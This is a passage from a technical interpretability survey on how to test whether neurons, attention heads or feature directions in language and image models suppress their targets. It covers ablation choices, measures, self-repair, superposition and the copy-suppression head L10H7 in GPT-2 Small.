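where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Say the target has a logit of 15, and the head supplies 0.3 of it. If removing the head shrinks the stream by 4%, the first term adds about 0.63 and the second takes away about 0.31. The logit rises by 0.3 even though the head was promoting the target. Rushing and Nanda saw zero ablation do this to a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where nothing except the normalisation could have responded. They suggest avoiding zero ablation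 or holding $S$ at its clean value, which in the example gives the correct change of −0.3.

Mean ablation is gentler than zero ablation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zeroing a head removes both its average output and its variation around that average, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Later layers therefore keep any constant they depend on. But the mean can be a value that the unit never takes. For example, a unit that is at 0 on half the prompts and at 10 on the rest has a mean of 5. Suppose a gated neuron in a later layer has a gate reading equal to the unit's activation $a$ and an input reading of $10-a$. The neuron's activation is 0 when $a$ is 0 or 10, but about 25 when $a$ is 5. If this neuron promotes the target, mean ablation will sharply raise the target, whatever the unit normally does.

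Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation with its activation on a different text, so the value is always one that occurs naturally. But the replacement can also carry content from the other text. Suppose the target is "Paris" and a head that has nothing to do with Paris is given its activation from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. The added content raises "Paris", so the head wrongly appears to have been inhibiting it. Averaging over many replacements helps, but McGrath and colleagues used 15 per prompt and still describe the method as noisy.

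Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer taking the replacement from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect, such as "The Louvre is in" for "The Colosseum is in". This probably keeps the network closest to its normal states, but it only tests what differs between the two prompts. A head that lowers the scores of all city names equally would have nearly the same activity on both prompts, so the swap would change almost nothing and the experimenter would miss the suppressor.

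Researchers have found at least one false suppressor of this general kind. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 Small completes with "Mary". Earlier work had found that head 0.10 (head 10 in layer 0) helps by signalling that "John" occurs twice. Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" by adding random noise to its embedding, then restored the head's normal output. The head now seemed to hurt the model's performance, as measured by probability or KL divergence. The negative effect disappeared when they replaced the second "John" with "Mary" instead of adding noise. The noise had largely destroyed the head's usual attention pattern, and they suspect that it put the whole model into a state unlike any that occurred in training.

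No single replacement is safe, so it makes sense to try two or three and check whether the sign of the effect stays the same. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats one analysis of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with counterfactual, mean and zero ablation. Under mean ablation, removing the neurons most closely tied to one domain lowered accuracy by 6.2 percentage points in that domain and 0.6 points elsewhere. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often don't state the replacement value, the measure or the reference data, although all three affect the result.

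### What to measure

In this example, a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with logits of 1, 2 and 0. A is the suspected target, and B is both the model's top answer and the correct one. The table shows how five measures respond to four ablations. KL divergence measures how far the ablated probabilities are from the clean ones, and the other columns show changes from the clean run.

| What the ablation does | A's logit | A's logit minus B's | A's probability | Loss | KL divergence |
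|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises A by 1 | +1 | +1 | +0.22 | +0.35 | 0.11 |
| Lowers B by 1 | 0 | +1 | +0.18 | +0.45 | 0.12 |
| Halves all logits | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.06 | +0.27 | 0.06 |
| Lowers A by 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.08 |

Only the first row shows what removing a suppressor of A should do, but the second row gets the same score on logit difference. The logit difference also rises in the third row, where the ablation has only made the model's predictions less confident overall. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this last case in particular. In these experiments, a model usually gives high probability to some wrong answer, so damage that flattens its predictions lowers that answer's probability most and can look like a specific effect.

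An arithmetic experiment gives an extreme example of this ambiguity. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) uses prompts whose worked examples make every sum one too high, so that the expected answer to 3 + 3 is 7. Removing a group of heads cut the share of such answers to 0% and raised the share of ordinary answers to 100% under all three replacement methods tested. If the ordinary answer were the target, the heads could look like very strong suppressors. But according to the paper, they compute the extra 1, which would make them promoters of 7 rather than suppressors of 6. Accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but measuring the logits of 6 and 7 separately could.

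Probability also can't go below zero, so a low starting value leaves little room to measure a drop. Zhang and Nanda saw this with head 11.10, one of two heads that earlier work had found to make the correct name less likely in the "John and Mary" task. In their corrupted runs, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The actual drop was 0.022, too small to pass their threshold of two standard deviations from the average head. The logit difference did detect the head. When they swapped in three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and probability failed to detect either head.

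Accuracy is an even coarser measure. Huang found that GPT-2 Small gets 0% on simple additions, so no ablation could lower its accuracy on them, though the log-probability of the right answer could still rise or fall. A suppressed target is usually not the model's top answer, so accuracy starts at zero and stays there unless the ablation makes the target the top answer.

Loss is minus the log-probability of the token that came next. The change in loss when a unit is removed measures whether the unit helps the model predict text, which is a different question from whether it suppresses its target. In the first row of the table, removing the suppressor of A raises the loss because B was correct. If A had been correct, the same ablation would have lowered the loss from 1.41 to 0.76. A unit's average effect on loss therefore depends on how often its target is the correct token.

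KL divergence compares the whole output before and after. If $p_t$ is the clean probability of token $t$ and $q_t$ its probability after the ablation,

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The KL divergence is never negative, so it gives the size of a change without its direction. In the table, it is 0.11 for removing a suppressor and 0.08 for removing a promoter, and these values don't show which is which. It is useful in circuit searches because it counts omitting a negative head as an error instead of an improvement. It can also show how much else an ablation has disturbed. If the target rises slightly while the KL divergence is very large, the unit probably does something more important than suppress the target.

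Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several measures, since this takes little computation compared with running the model, and they trust the logit difference most when the measures disagree. For a suspected suppressor, researchers should report the centred logits of the target and its rival alongside the logit difference.

### Reversing the test and varying the dose

If removing the unit raises the target, adding its activity where it was idle should lower the target. Either result would meet the definition of suppression, but an artefact can produce one of them fairly easily. A single artefact is much less likely to produce both, because the two tests start from different states and change the unit's activity in opposite directions.

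A real suppressor can still fail one of the two tests, removal or insertion. Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If either of two units is enough to produce an effect, removing one does nothing, but adding one where both were absent produces the effect. For example, the earlier feature with two inhibitors of −5 each stays off when one is removed, but if both are idle and the feature is at 3, inserting either one switches it off. If a unit instead needs a partner to suppress the target, removing it releases the target, but inserting it alone has no effect. When the two tests disagree, the next step is to remove or insert units in groups. Until then, the claim should cover only the intervention that had an effect.

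The inserted activity should be of a size that occurs naturally. Multiplying a unit's activation by 50 will lower almost any target, whichever unit is chosen, because the network stops working properly. Scaling the activation in steps is more informative. If removing a unit completely raises the target by 2, removing a quarter, half and three quarters of its activity might raise it by 0.5, 1 and 1.5. If the first three steps do nothing and the last adds the whole 2, the effect may come from some peculiarity of the final value or from a threshold in a later part of the network. The experimenter can check for a threshold by seeing whether the jump falls inside the unit's natural range.

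Ahmad and colleagues tested the shape of such a response on held-out doses. In models that judge statements true or false, they varied the one or two neurons that account for most of the verdict and recorded what later neurons contributed. They fitted a straight line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then ran the model at ½ and −½. The line predicted the new results with a median error of 9% of each neuron's range. Past −1 the response flattened out, so they claim it is linear only between the activations that the two prompts naturally produce. A suppressor's dose curve is worth testing the same way, with some doses left out of the fit.

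### When the unit is a direction

Learned features and other directions need an extra check, because patching a direction changes only part of a layer's activity. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a direction of length 1, and $\mathbf{a}_A$ and $\mathbf{a}_B$ are a layer's activations on two prompts, patching from A into B gives

$$\mathbf{a}_B' = \mathbf{a}_B + (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_A - \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{a}_B)\,\mathbf{v}$$

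Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how patching along a direction $\mathbf{v}$ can change the output through a mechanism that the model never uses. Take an MLP layer with two coordinates. The first is 3 on prompt A and −3 on prompt B, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would lower the target if it were active, but it is 0 on both prompts. Let $\mathbf{v}$ point halfway between the two coordinate axes, at $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching A's component along $\mathbf{v}$ into B adds (3, 3) to B's activations, changing them from (−3, 0) to (0, 3). The second coordinate is now active, so the target falls.

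An experimenter would conclude that $\mathbf{v}$ suppresses the target on prompts like A, although the harmful coordinate is 0 on A. Researchers can easily make this mistake because they often search for the direction that changes the output most, and a mixture like this scores well. Makelov and colleagues found a real example in the "John and Mary" task, where a direction in one MLP layer seemed to carry the positions of the names, although the layer as a whole contributed almost nothing.

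Two checks expose the problem in the toy case. The first is to copy the layer's entire activation from A into B. This gives (3, 0), which has no effect on the target, so patching the whole layer has less effect than patching one direction inside it. The second is to remove the part of $\mathbf{v}$ that later weights map to zero and patch again. Only the dormant coordinate is left, and it is the same on both prompts, so the patch changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues also think directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion than directions inside an MLP layer.

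The same algebra is also consistent with a layer containing two directions that both matter and normally cancel, so that patching one of them upsets the balance. In that case the suppressing direction would be real. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts contains such a pair, but Ahmad and colleagues note that later work contests the claim that these patches act through dormant pathways.

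### Controls

Like a screen by ablation, this test needs a baseline of random units of similar size from the same layer. These controls should also fire about as often as the suspected suppressor on the test prompts. Removing a neuron that is silent on 99% of the prompts can change almost nothing, so mostly silent controls would make any active neuron look special.

Huang's study shows how to run the comparison, although it looked for heads that help rather than hinder. Huang chose the five heads whose removal most reduced GPT-2 Small's log-probability of the right word on 100 copying prompts, then tested them on 100 new prompts. Removing them reduced the log-probability by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.03 for random sets of five heads and 0.05 for sets from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets produced as large a reduction, which gives $p = 1/1001$ under the usual formula of adding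 1 to both counts. Huang didn't match heads on output size or firing rate. Matching on these would matter more for neurons and features than for heads.

Another control is to measure outputs that the unit should not affect. If removing a supposed suppressor of "Paris" raises "London", "banana" and "because" by the same amount, the effect is not specific to "Paris". This check weakened part of Huang's result. The five heads seemed to matter more for copying than for arithmetic, but random sets of heads showed as large a gap fairly often ($p = 0.078$). With 500 examples instead of 200, the gap shrank and the $p$-value rose to 0.27. The heads clearly affected the output, but little evidence remained that their effect was specific to copying.

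Both experiments used separate prompts for selection and testing. For a suppressor, the experimenter should use only the selection prompts to make every choice, including the replacement value, the rival and the dose. Trying three replacements on the test prompts and reporting the best one loses much of the benefit of keeping those prompts separate.

### Self-repair

Even in a sound experiment, ablating an inhibitory unit can barely raise the target's logit, because later units compensate for the change. This is called self-repair. Suppose a unit lowers the target's logit by 1.2. Ablating it has a direct effect of +1.2. But a later unit promotes the target less when the target's score is already high, so its contribution falls by 0.9, and the total effect is only +0.3.

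To separate the two, run the model normally and store the output of every later head and MLP layer, along with the final normalisation scale. Then ablate the unit again and overwrite each later output with its stored value. Nothing can respond this time, so the target rises by the full 1.2. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect in this way:

$$\text{DE} = Y(x \mid \text{do}(Z=z',\, M=m(x))) - Y(x)$$

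Here $Y$ is the target's logit on prompt $x$, $Z$ is the unit, $z'$ is its replacement value, and $M$ is every other part, held at its clean value $m(x)$. The "do" marks values that the experimenter sets. Leaving $M$ free gives the total effect. Freeing the later parts one at a time shows which of them produce the response. In the example, freeing only the promoter reduces the rise from 1.2 to 0.3.

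When McGrath and colleagues removed attention layers from the middle of their model, later layers made up about 70% of the drop in the top answer's score. Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several models and found that this compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the original loss, so removing a head that promoted a token raised that token's score. An ordinary ablation would make that head look like a suppressor, but holding the later parts at their clean values reveals that its own contribution was positive. Both studies focused on parts that promote an answer, so their percentages are only a rough guide to how much a network compensates for losing a suppressor.

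Some of this repair happens without any later unit compensating. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of it to the normalisation scale, which magnifies what remains after an ablation. Ahmad and colleagues put that share at no more than 4.5% in the cases they audited. The difference may come from the intervention, because Ahmad and colleagues swapped in activity from the opposite kind of prompt, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

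Recent evidence suggests something simpler than "repair", a word that also implies the network detects damage and reacts to it. Ahmad and colleagues found neurons that oppose the verdict in normal runs, in proportion to the strength of the signal they receive from the neurons carrying the verdict. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal to one such neuron in Gemma-2-9B-it, its contribution to the gap between the right and wrong answers rose steadily from −2.1 to +3.9. The neuron had opposed the signal from the start, and its opposition shrank as the signal weakened. With only the two end points, it would have looked as if a dormant backup had switched on.

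Of the 81 neurons and other directions they could test, 52 behaved like this, 16 moved with the signal, and 13 showed no reliable response. They had picked directions that write words related to truth or falsehood and studied only one task, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) also reports layers counteracting earlier ones in runs without ablation, several times on nearly every token. A suppressor's strength therefore depends on how active the unit it opposes is, and a test on prompts where that unit is barely active will find little or no suppression.

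Self-repair can also let one suppressor compensate for the loss of another, so that removing either alone seems to do nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) addresses the same problem for helpful heads by removing the main heads first, then ranking the others by the effect of removing them too. On the "John and Mary" task, the paper scores each ranking by how often it places a known backup head above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 0.5. Rankings based on removing heads one at a time scored 0.60 to 0.75, depending on the replacement value. Rankings based on removing them after the main heads scored 0.94 to 0.97 across all four replacement values.

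## Showing that there was something to suppress

A unit inhibits its target on a given input only if the target would otherwise have been active. A contribution of −5 switches off a ReLU feature whose other inputs add up to 3, but changes nothing if the feature is already off. The unit's weight and contribution are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the unit had an effect. It also helps to know how much positive input the target received and where it came from.

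### Images that push a feature both ways

Hamblin and colleagues give two reasons to distrust the images that produce a feature's most negative values before the ReLU as evidence of what inhibits it in an image model. A very negative value doesn't benefit the network, and people struggle to see how the images relate to the feature. They showed 48 participants six images that strongly activate a feature in InceptionV1, then asked them to pick the most activating and the most inhibiting image from nine others. Participants recognised the activating image well at every depth. They were significantly better at finding the inhibiting image in the first layer, where it is roughly the activating pattern with its colours reversed, than in the middle and late layers.

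Hamblin and colleagues look instead for images where inhibition cancels real excitation. They start by splitting the feature's value before the ReLU, $f$, into contributions from the units of an earlier layer. If unit $i$ has activation $h_i$, its attribution is

$$S_i = h_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

The positive attributions add up to $E^+$, and the sizes of the negative ones add up to $E^-$:

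$$E^+ = \sum_i \max(S_i, 0), \qquad E^- = \sum_i \max(-S_i, 0), \qquad f \approx E^+ - E^-$$

If three units contribute 4, 2 and −5, then $E^+$ is 6, $E^-$ is 5, and $f$ should be about 1.

When only one linear step separates the two layers, the difference equals $f$ exactly, apart from any constant the step adds. With more layers between them, it is an approximation. Hamblin and colleagues tested it on 20 random output classes in several models, using the validation images of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. At most layers, the difference correlated almost perfectly with the class's logit. The correlation was much weaker at the pixels, which they expected because pixel intensities have a nonlinear relationship to later activity. It was also weaker in models with batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations and shifts them by a constant. Gradients don't capture such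 constants, which probably explains part of the drop.

The two quantities can be highly correlated even if one is always twice the other. Hamblin and colleagues only needed to pick out images, so a difference in scale didn't matter. But estimating how active the feature would have been without the inhibition also requires checking that the scales match.

*Maximally tense images* are those where both sums are large. An image with an $E^+$ of 20 and an $E^-$ of 21 gives the feature a value of −1, and a blank wall might give it nearly the same value with both sums close to zero. Without the negative contributions, the first image would raise the feature to 20, while the wall would leave it near zero.

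### A curve detector

Hamblin and colleagues applied this to mixed3b:379, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to curves at a particular orientation. Patches of plain colour produced almost no positive or negative attribution. Curves at the neuron's preferred orientation produced a large $E^+$, and curves at the opposing orientation produced a large $E^-$. Ranking images by their most negative value would select these opposing curves, although little in them would have made the neuron fire even without inhibition.

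Some of the tense images contain a preferred curve in one place and an inhibitory curve in another. These are easy to understand because a heat map of the attributions shows excitation and inhibition in different parts of the image. In other tense images, both come from the same place through different channels (the separate features that a layer computes at each position). These are harder to interpret because the heat map marks the same patch as both excitatory and inhibitory.

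Inhibition can weaken a neuron's activation without silencing it. The pattern that most inhibits mixed3b:9, another neuron in the layer, suggests that low frequencies (smooth areas without fine detail) inhibit it. On tense images, this inhibition keeps the neuron's activation moderate.

### Overlap that the network cancels

Hamblin and colleagues themselves raise a difficulty with tense images. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity, which researchers call superposition. For example, two hidden neurons could represent a car as (1, 0), a boat as (0, 1) and a dog as (1, 1). A car detector that subtracts the second neuron from the first gets 1 for a car, −1 for a boat (which ReLU turns into 0) and 0 for a dog. For the dog, $E^+$ and $E^-$ are both 1, so the dog is a tense image for the car detector, although dogs have nothing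 to do with cars. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together, because a car and a boat in one image also produce (1, 1), and the detector then outputs 0 even though a car is present.

Ablating the second neuron's negative weight would make the car detector fire on dogs, so the neuron does suppress the detector. But the weight cancels excitation that comes only from the way the network stores dogs, which ablation doesn't reveal. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network has learned to use dogs as evidence against cars.

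Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small networks that compute the absolute values of six numbers. Because $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, each number needs two hidden neurons, or twelve in all. In a network with twelve hidden neurons, each input contributed only to its own output. With ten, eight or six, a single input also made large positive and negative contributions to unrelated outputs, but these cancelled out. The smaller networks still performed well with one active input, but their errors grew as more inputs became active at once.

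They also trained networks on XOR, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of a pair of inputs is on. This task requires negative weights even when there are plenty of neurons. When both inputs are on, a hidden "or" feature excites the output and a hidden "and" feature cancels the excitation. This is inhibition between related features, and the two sums alone aren't enough to distinguish it from cancelled overlap.

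Nobody knows the true features of InceptionV1, so Hamblin and colleagues looked for an indirect sign of overlap there. If a stored pattern overlaps with many others, the same images should have large attributions for many features. They took 20 random units per layer, collected the images with the largest total attributions for each, and computed the share of the collected images that were distinct:

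$$U = \frac{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{n} X_i\right|}{nm}$$

Here $X_i$ is the set of $m$ images for feature $i$, and $n$ is the number of features. $U$ is 1 when no two features share an image, and its lowest possible value with 20 features is 0.05. For the images that activate each unit most, $U$ stayed near 1 at every depth. For the images with the largest attributions, it fell substantially in deeper layers. Some images were among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features, and each showed a single clear subject, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. Hamblin and colleagues think this favours superposition over the alternative that the images contain many things.

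That seems plausible, but there could be another explanation for the dogs. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so many late features must help to distinguish breeds. A dog's face might excite and inhibit a lot of these features because that helps to identify the breed.

### Telling the two apart

Hamblin and colleagues suggest separating the overlapping features first. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to do this for early layers. It finds features that match the known curve neurons and others that respond to orientations that had no neuron. Researchers could recompute $E^+$ and $E^-$ over such features. In the earlier example, a single "dog" feature would contribute 1 − 1 = 0 to the car detector, so the tension would disappear. It would remain in the XOR network, because "or" and "and" are separate features there.

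Even between the right features, some weights may be spurious. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that when features share a small space, the connections between them do too, so unrelated features get nonzero weights. They call these interference weights and propose several ways to identify them. Removing a real weight should increase the model's prediction error, while removing an interference weight should leave it unchanged or reduce it. Real weights should also recur in models trained from different random starting points, and interference weights mostly shouldn't. The paper describes its results, all from toy models, as very preliminary. The error test also has to be run after the change to features, because removing the second neuron's negative weight in the car example would increase the error too.

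One toy model has two groups of features that never occur together. Some of the weights between the groups are very large and negative, but they have nothing to suppress because the two features they connect are never active at the same time. So a search for the most negative weights can easily turn up connections that have no effect.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of positive input being suppressed in a one-layer transformer. One learned feature fires on newlines in blocks of computer code, but its strongest negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. In code, the attention heads give the feature similar positive input on newlines and on other whitespace, and the negative weights cancel this input on the other whitespace. They are also among the weights into the feature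 whose removal most increases the model's error. This is good evidence of inhibition because it identifies the positive input, when it is suppressed, and which weights suppress it.

For weights that act directly on a token's logit, Turner and colleagues estimate how much each weight changes the output with

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

where $w$ is the weight, $s$ is the activation of the unit it comes from, and $p$ is the target's probability. If the target never has any probability, the score is near zero however large the weight. But $p$ is the probability with the weight in place, so a strong suppressor can hide its own importance. Take logits of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, and a unit that subtracts 8 from A's. A's probability falls from 0.67 to 0.0007. The formula gives a score of 0.02, while the KL divergence it is meant to estimate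 is 1.09. A fair measure of support has to leave out the unit's own effect.

### Why suppression neurons fire before the tokens they suppress

Gurnee and colleagues noticed that suppression neurons fire far more often before the tokens they suppress. They suggest that such a neuron fires whenever one of these tokens is plausible, which would produce this pattern without any fault in the neuron. Suppose a year is plausible at 100 of 1,000 positions in a text, and comes next at 40 of those and nowhere else. The neuron fires before all 40 years and before 60 of the 960 other tokens, or about 6%. It is therefore 16 times as likely to fire when a year comes next, even though it can't tell which of the 100 positions will have one.

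Such a neuron is useful if the rest of the model is overconfident. Suppose the model gives years a total probability of 0.6 at those 100 positions without the neuron and 0.4 with it, which matches how often a year follows. The neuron then raises the loss from 0.51 to 0.92 at the 40 positions where a year follows and lowers it from 0.92 to 0.51 at the other 60, so the average loss falls by 0.08.

Because many neurons raise or lower the same class, Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neurons form an ensemble. Each neuron's estimate of whether, say, a year comes next has a partly independent error, so together they give a more robust and better calibrated estimate. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, tokens given a probability of 0.4 turn up 40% of the time. If the errors were fully independent, averaging the estimates of four neurons would halve the typical error.

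In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) tested part of this idea in GPT-2 XL. They took 32 of the most active prediction and suppression neurons for "-ing" and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the neurons' activations whether the next token ended in "-ing". The best single-neuron probes used suppression neurons and did about as well as the model itself, which supports the view that these neurons track how plausible their targets are. Probes on groups of neurons always beat probes on one, but this is weaker evidence that the neurons act as an ensemble, because a classifier usually improves with more inputs. The result also doesn't show that the model combines the neurons as the probes do, or that the neurons' errors are independent.

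Lad and colleagues also applied the logit lens after every layer and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens. Entropy sometimes rose in the final layers of Pythia models, where suppression neurons are most common. This would be consistent with suppression neurons reducing overconfidence, although in other cases they might sharpen a prediction by making other tokens less likely.

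The model may have so many similar neurons for other reasons. Gurnee and colleagues mention that training penalises large weights, which favours spreading a job over several neurons, and that some neurons may be left over from earlier in training. Other neurons may share their common triggers but respond to different rare ones. Very few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which supports either this last explanation or an ensemble.

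More recent work suggests that groups of neurons suppress tokens together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) divides neurons into communities and keeps those that pass causal tests on at least ten held-out prompts. A language model then labels each community based on its prompts and the predictions before and after ablation, and classifies 19.5% of them as token suppression. One neuron could still account for most of a community's suppression, so this doesn't establish that the members correct one another's errors.

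The ensemble explanation could be tested directly by replacing the whole group with one of its members, scaled up so that it lowers the class's score by the same average amount. If the other neurons only add strength, the model's calibration should stay about the same. If they average out independent errors, calibration should get worse, and adding the neurons back in random order should gradually restore it. If each neuron instead handles its own rare contexts, removing it should do most of its damage in those contexts.

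### Measuring support, then the effect

The same approach can test any suspected suppressor. Researchers can measure how strongly the rest of the model supports the target, sort the prompts by that support, and check whether the unit's effect grows with it.

If the output is a token, the logit lens can measure its support in the residual stream just before the unit acts. This measurement misses support from later layers and can be unreliable early in the network, so comparing it with the token's score when the unit is ablated is useful. If the output is a feature, its support is the total input before the activation function, minus the unit's contribution.

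The scale used to measure the effect also matters. In the table below, A competes with two tokens whose logits are 1 and 0. One unit always subtracts 1 from A's logit, and another subtracts half of A's logit whenever that logit is positive.

| A's logit without the unit | A's probability without the unit | Fixed unit: change in logit | Fixed unit: change in probability | Proportional unit: change in logit | Proportional unit: change in probability |
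|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.005 | −1 | −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.21 | −1 | −0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.24 | −1 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.94 | −1 | −0.09 | −2 | −0.27 |
| 6 | 0.99 | −1 | −0.02 | −3 | −0.15 |

The fixed unit's effect on probability grows and then shrinks only because of the softmax. The probability column shows where there was something to suppress, and the logit column shows whether the unit responds to it. With a ReLU target, the effect on the output can also grow while the unit's contribution stays constant. A constant input of −5 lowers the target's output by 0, 3, 5 and 5 when the support is 0, 3, 5 and 8.

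The effect can also appear to grow with support because of how the two are calculated. If support is the target's score in the ablated run, and the effect is that score minus the score in the normal run, then any chance increase in the ablated score raises both. Resample ablation makes this likely, because each replacement text adds its own content. Measuring support with one set of replacement texts and the effect with another removes this source of error.

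Sometimes the weights predict that a component's contribution should become more negative as its target gains support. This is true of a depletion neuron, in the scheme of Gerstner and Schütze, because it reads a direction and writes against it. Training provides another check, because a suppressor should become useful only once there is something to suppress. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studies models with 160 million parameters on sentences where one name occurs twice. It counts a head as a suppressor only if the head lowers support for the repeated name and its effect has the same sign on separate prompts and when the names are swapped. Fifteen heads in one model and 14 in another met these criteria. Heads that copy the repeated name were already harmful early in training, and the suppressors became strongly helpful later.

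Sorting prompts by support still gives only a correlation, since prompts that strongly support a target may differ in other ways. To change the support directly, one can patch in activity that promotes the target before the suspected unit acts. If the unit's contribution stays the same as the support rises, the unit may still suppress the target, but it isn't responding to the target's support. Ahmad and colleagues did something similar when they varied the neurons that carry a true-or-false verdict and found that later neurons opposed them in proportion.

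## A worked case: the attention head that suppresses copying

Researchers have applied most of the tests described so far to one attention head in GPT-2 Small, L10H7 (head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero). This is the head mentioned earlier that looks harmful on a narrow task but helps on ordinary text. Its case shows how much work it takes to explain a negative measurement, and how much can remain unexplained afterwards.

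### A head that wrote against the right answer

The narrow task was indirect-object identification, the "John and Mary" task from earlier sections, in which John gives something to Mary and the model has to supply the indirect object, "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-2 Small on over 100,000 such sentences. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average difference was 3.56 logits.

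To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a task sentence but replaced one head's direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a matching sentence about three unrelated people. They left the other heads' activity unchanged. For three heads, the swap sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John". Wang and colleagues called these name mover heads because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For two other heads, L10H7 and L11H10, the swap increased the lead of "Mary". These were named negative name mover heads because they lower the output scores of the names they attend to.

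Wang and colleagues also checked the weights. They took the model's representation of each name after the first MLP layer, passed it through a negative head's output weights, and listed the five tokens that the result lowered most. The list included the name 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

It was unclear why training would keep a head that makes right answers less likely. Wang and colleagues guessed that the negative heads make the model less confident, because a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The guess was reasonable, but their sentences couldn't show what the heads respond to. The right answer was always a word copied from earlier in the sentence, so a head that suppresses right answers would have behaved the same as one that suppresses copied words.

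### The hypothesis

McDougall and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2023 and was published in 2024, looked at the head on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. They propose that it mainly does *copy suppression*, which has three steps. For the phrase "All's fair in love and", these are:

1. **Prior copying.** Earlier parts of the model raise the score of a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
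2. **Attention.** L10H7 responds to this prediction by attending to the earlier "love".
3. **Suppression.** It adds a vector that lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

This would solve the puzzle, because the head suppresses copying in both sentences, and copying gives the wrong word in one and the right word in the other. In the naming task, the name movers copy "Mary", L10H7 attends to "Mary", and the score of "Mary" falls. McDougall and colleagues note that on this task the negative heads don't lower the right name enough to change the model's top prediction.

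The hypothesis also explains a second finding. In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described heads that make a model less likely to continue a repeated sequence. If a random sequence contains "blue seven" and "blue" comes up again, most heads that react to the repetition make the model more likely to predict "seven", but these heads make it less likely. McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on this task and on the naming task. Among heads with positive scores on both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 scored higher than every other head on each task. Random sequences have no grammar or indirect objects, so an explanation specific to the naming task would not account for this.

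### The output weights

An attention head has two sets of weights that researchers can study separately. One set determines how much attention each earlier position gets, and the other determines what the head writes once it attends there.

To study what L10H7 writes, McDougall and colleagues calculated its effect on every token's logit if it attended entirely to one token. They did this for each token in the vocabulary, using the matrix

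$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Here $W_E$ holds the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer, $W_{OV}$ is the head's output weights, and $W_U$ holds the unembedding vectors. The expression includes $\text{MLP}_0$ because later layers of GPT-2 Small rely mostly on its output for each token. Deleting the original input vectors after that layer reduced the model's loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

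Each column of the matrix lists what happens when the head attends to one token. With invented numbers and a vocabulary of three, a copy suppressor would look like this:

| Change in the logit of | Attending to "love" | Attending to "war" | Attending to "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" | −3.0 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| "war" | −0.4 | −2.5 | 0.0 |
| "fair" | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.8 |

The most negative number in each column is on the diagonal, where a token lowers its own logit. In the real matrix, 84.70% of tokens are among the ten tokens whose logits they lower most. A random ranking would put a token in its own bottom ten about once in 5,000 times. The result doesn't depend on centring the logits, because adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change its ranking.

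This rules out the idea that the head suppresses only names, or only the answers to one kind of question. The main exceptions are words such as "of", "that", "their" and "the". They fit the hypothesis, since "the" is not much more likely to come next in a text just because it has already appeared, so copying it would do little to improve a model's predictions. But McDougall and colleagues point out that the exceptions fit other explanations of why the head exists equally well.

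The calculation assumes that the head attends to one position and that this position holds information about only one token. Neither assumption holds in real text, so the researchers also collected cases from OpenWebText where L10H7 gave an earlier token more than 10% of its attention, and measured the head's direct effect. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head suppressed most, which is fairly close to the prediction from the weights.

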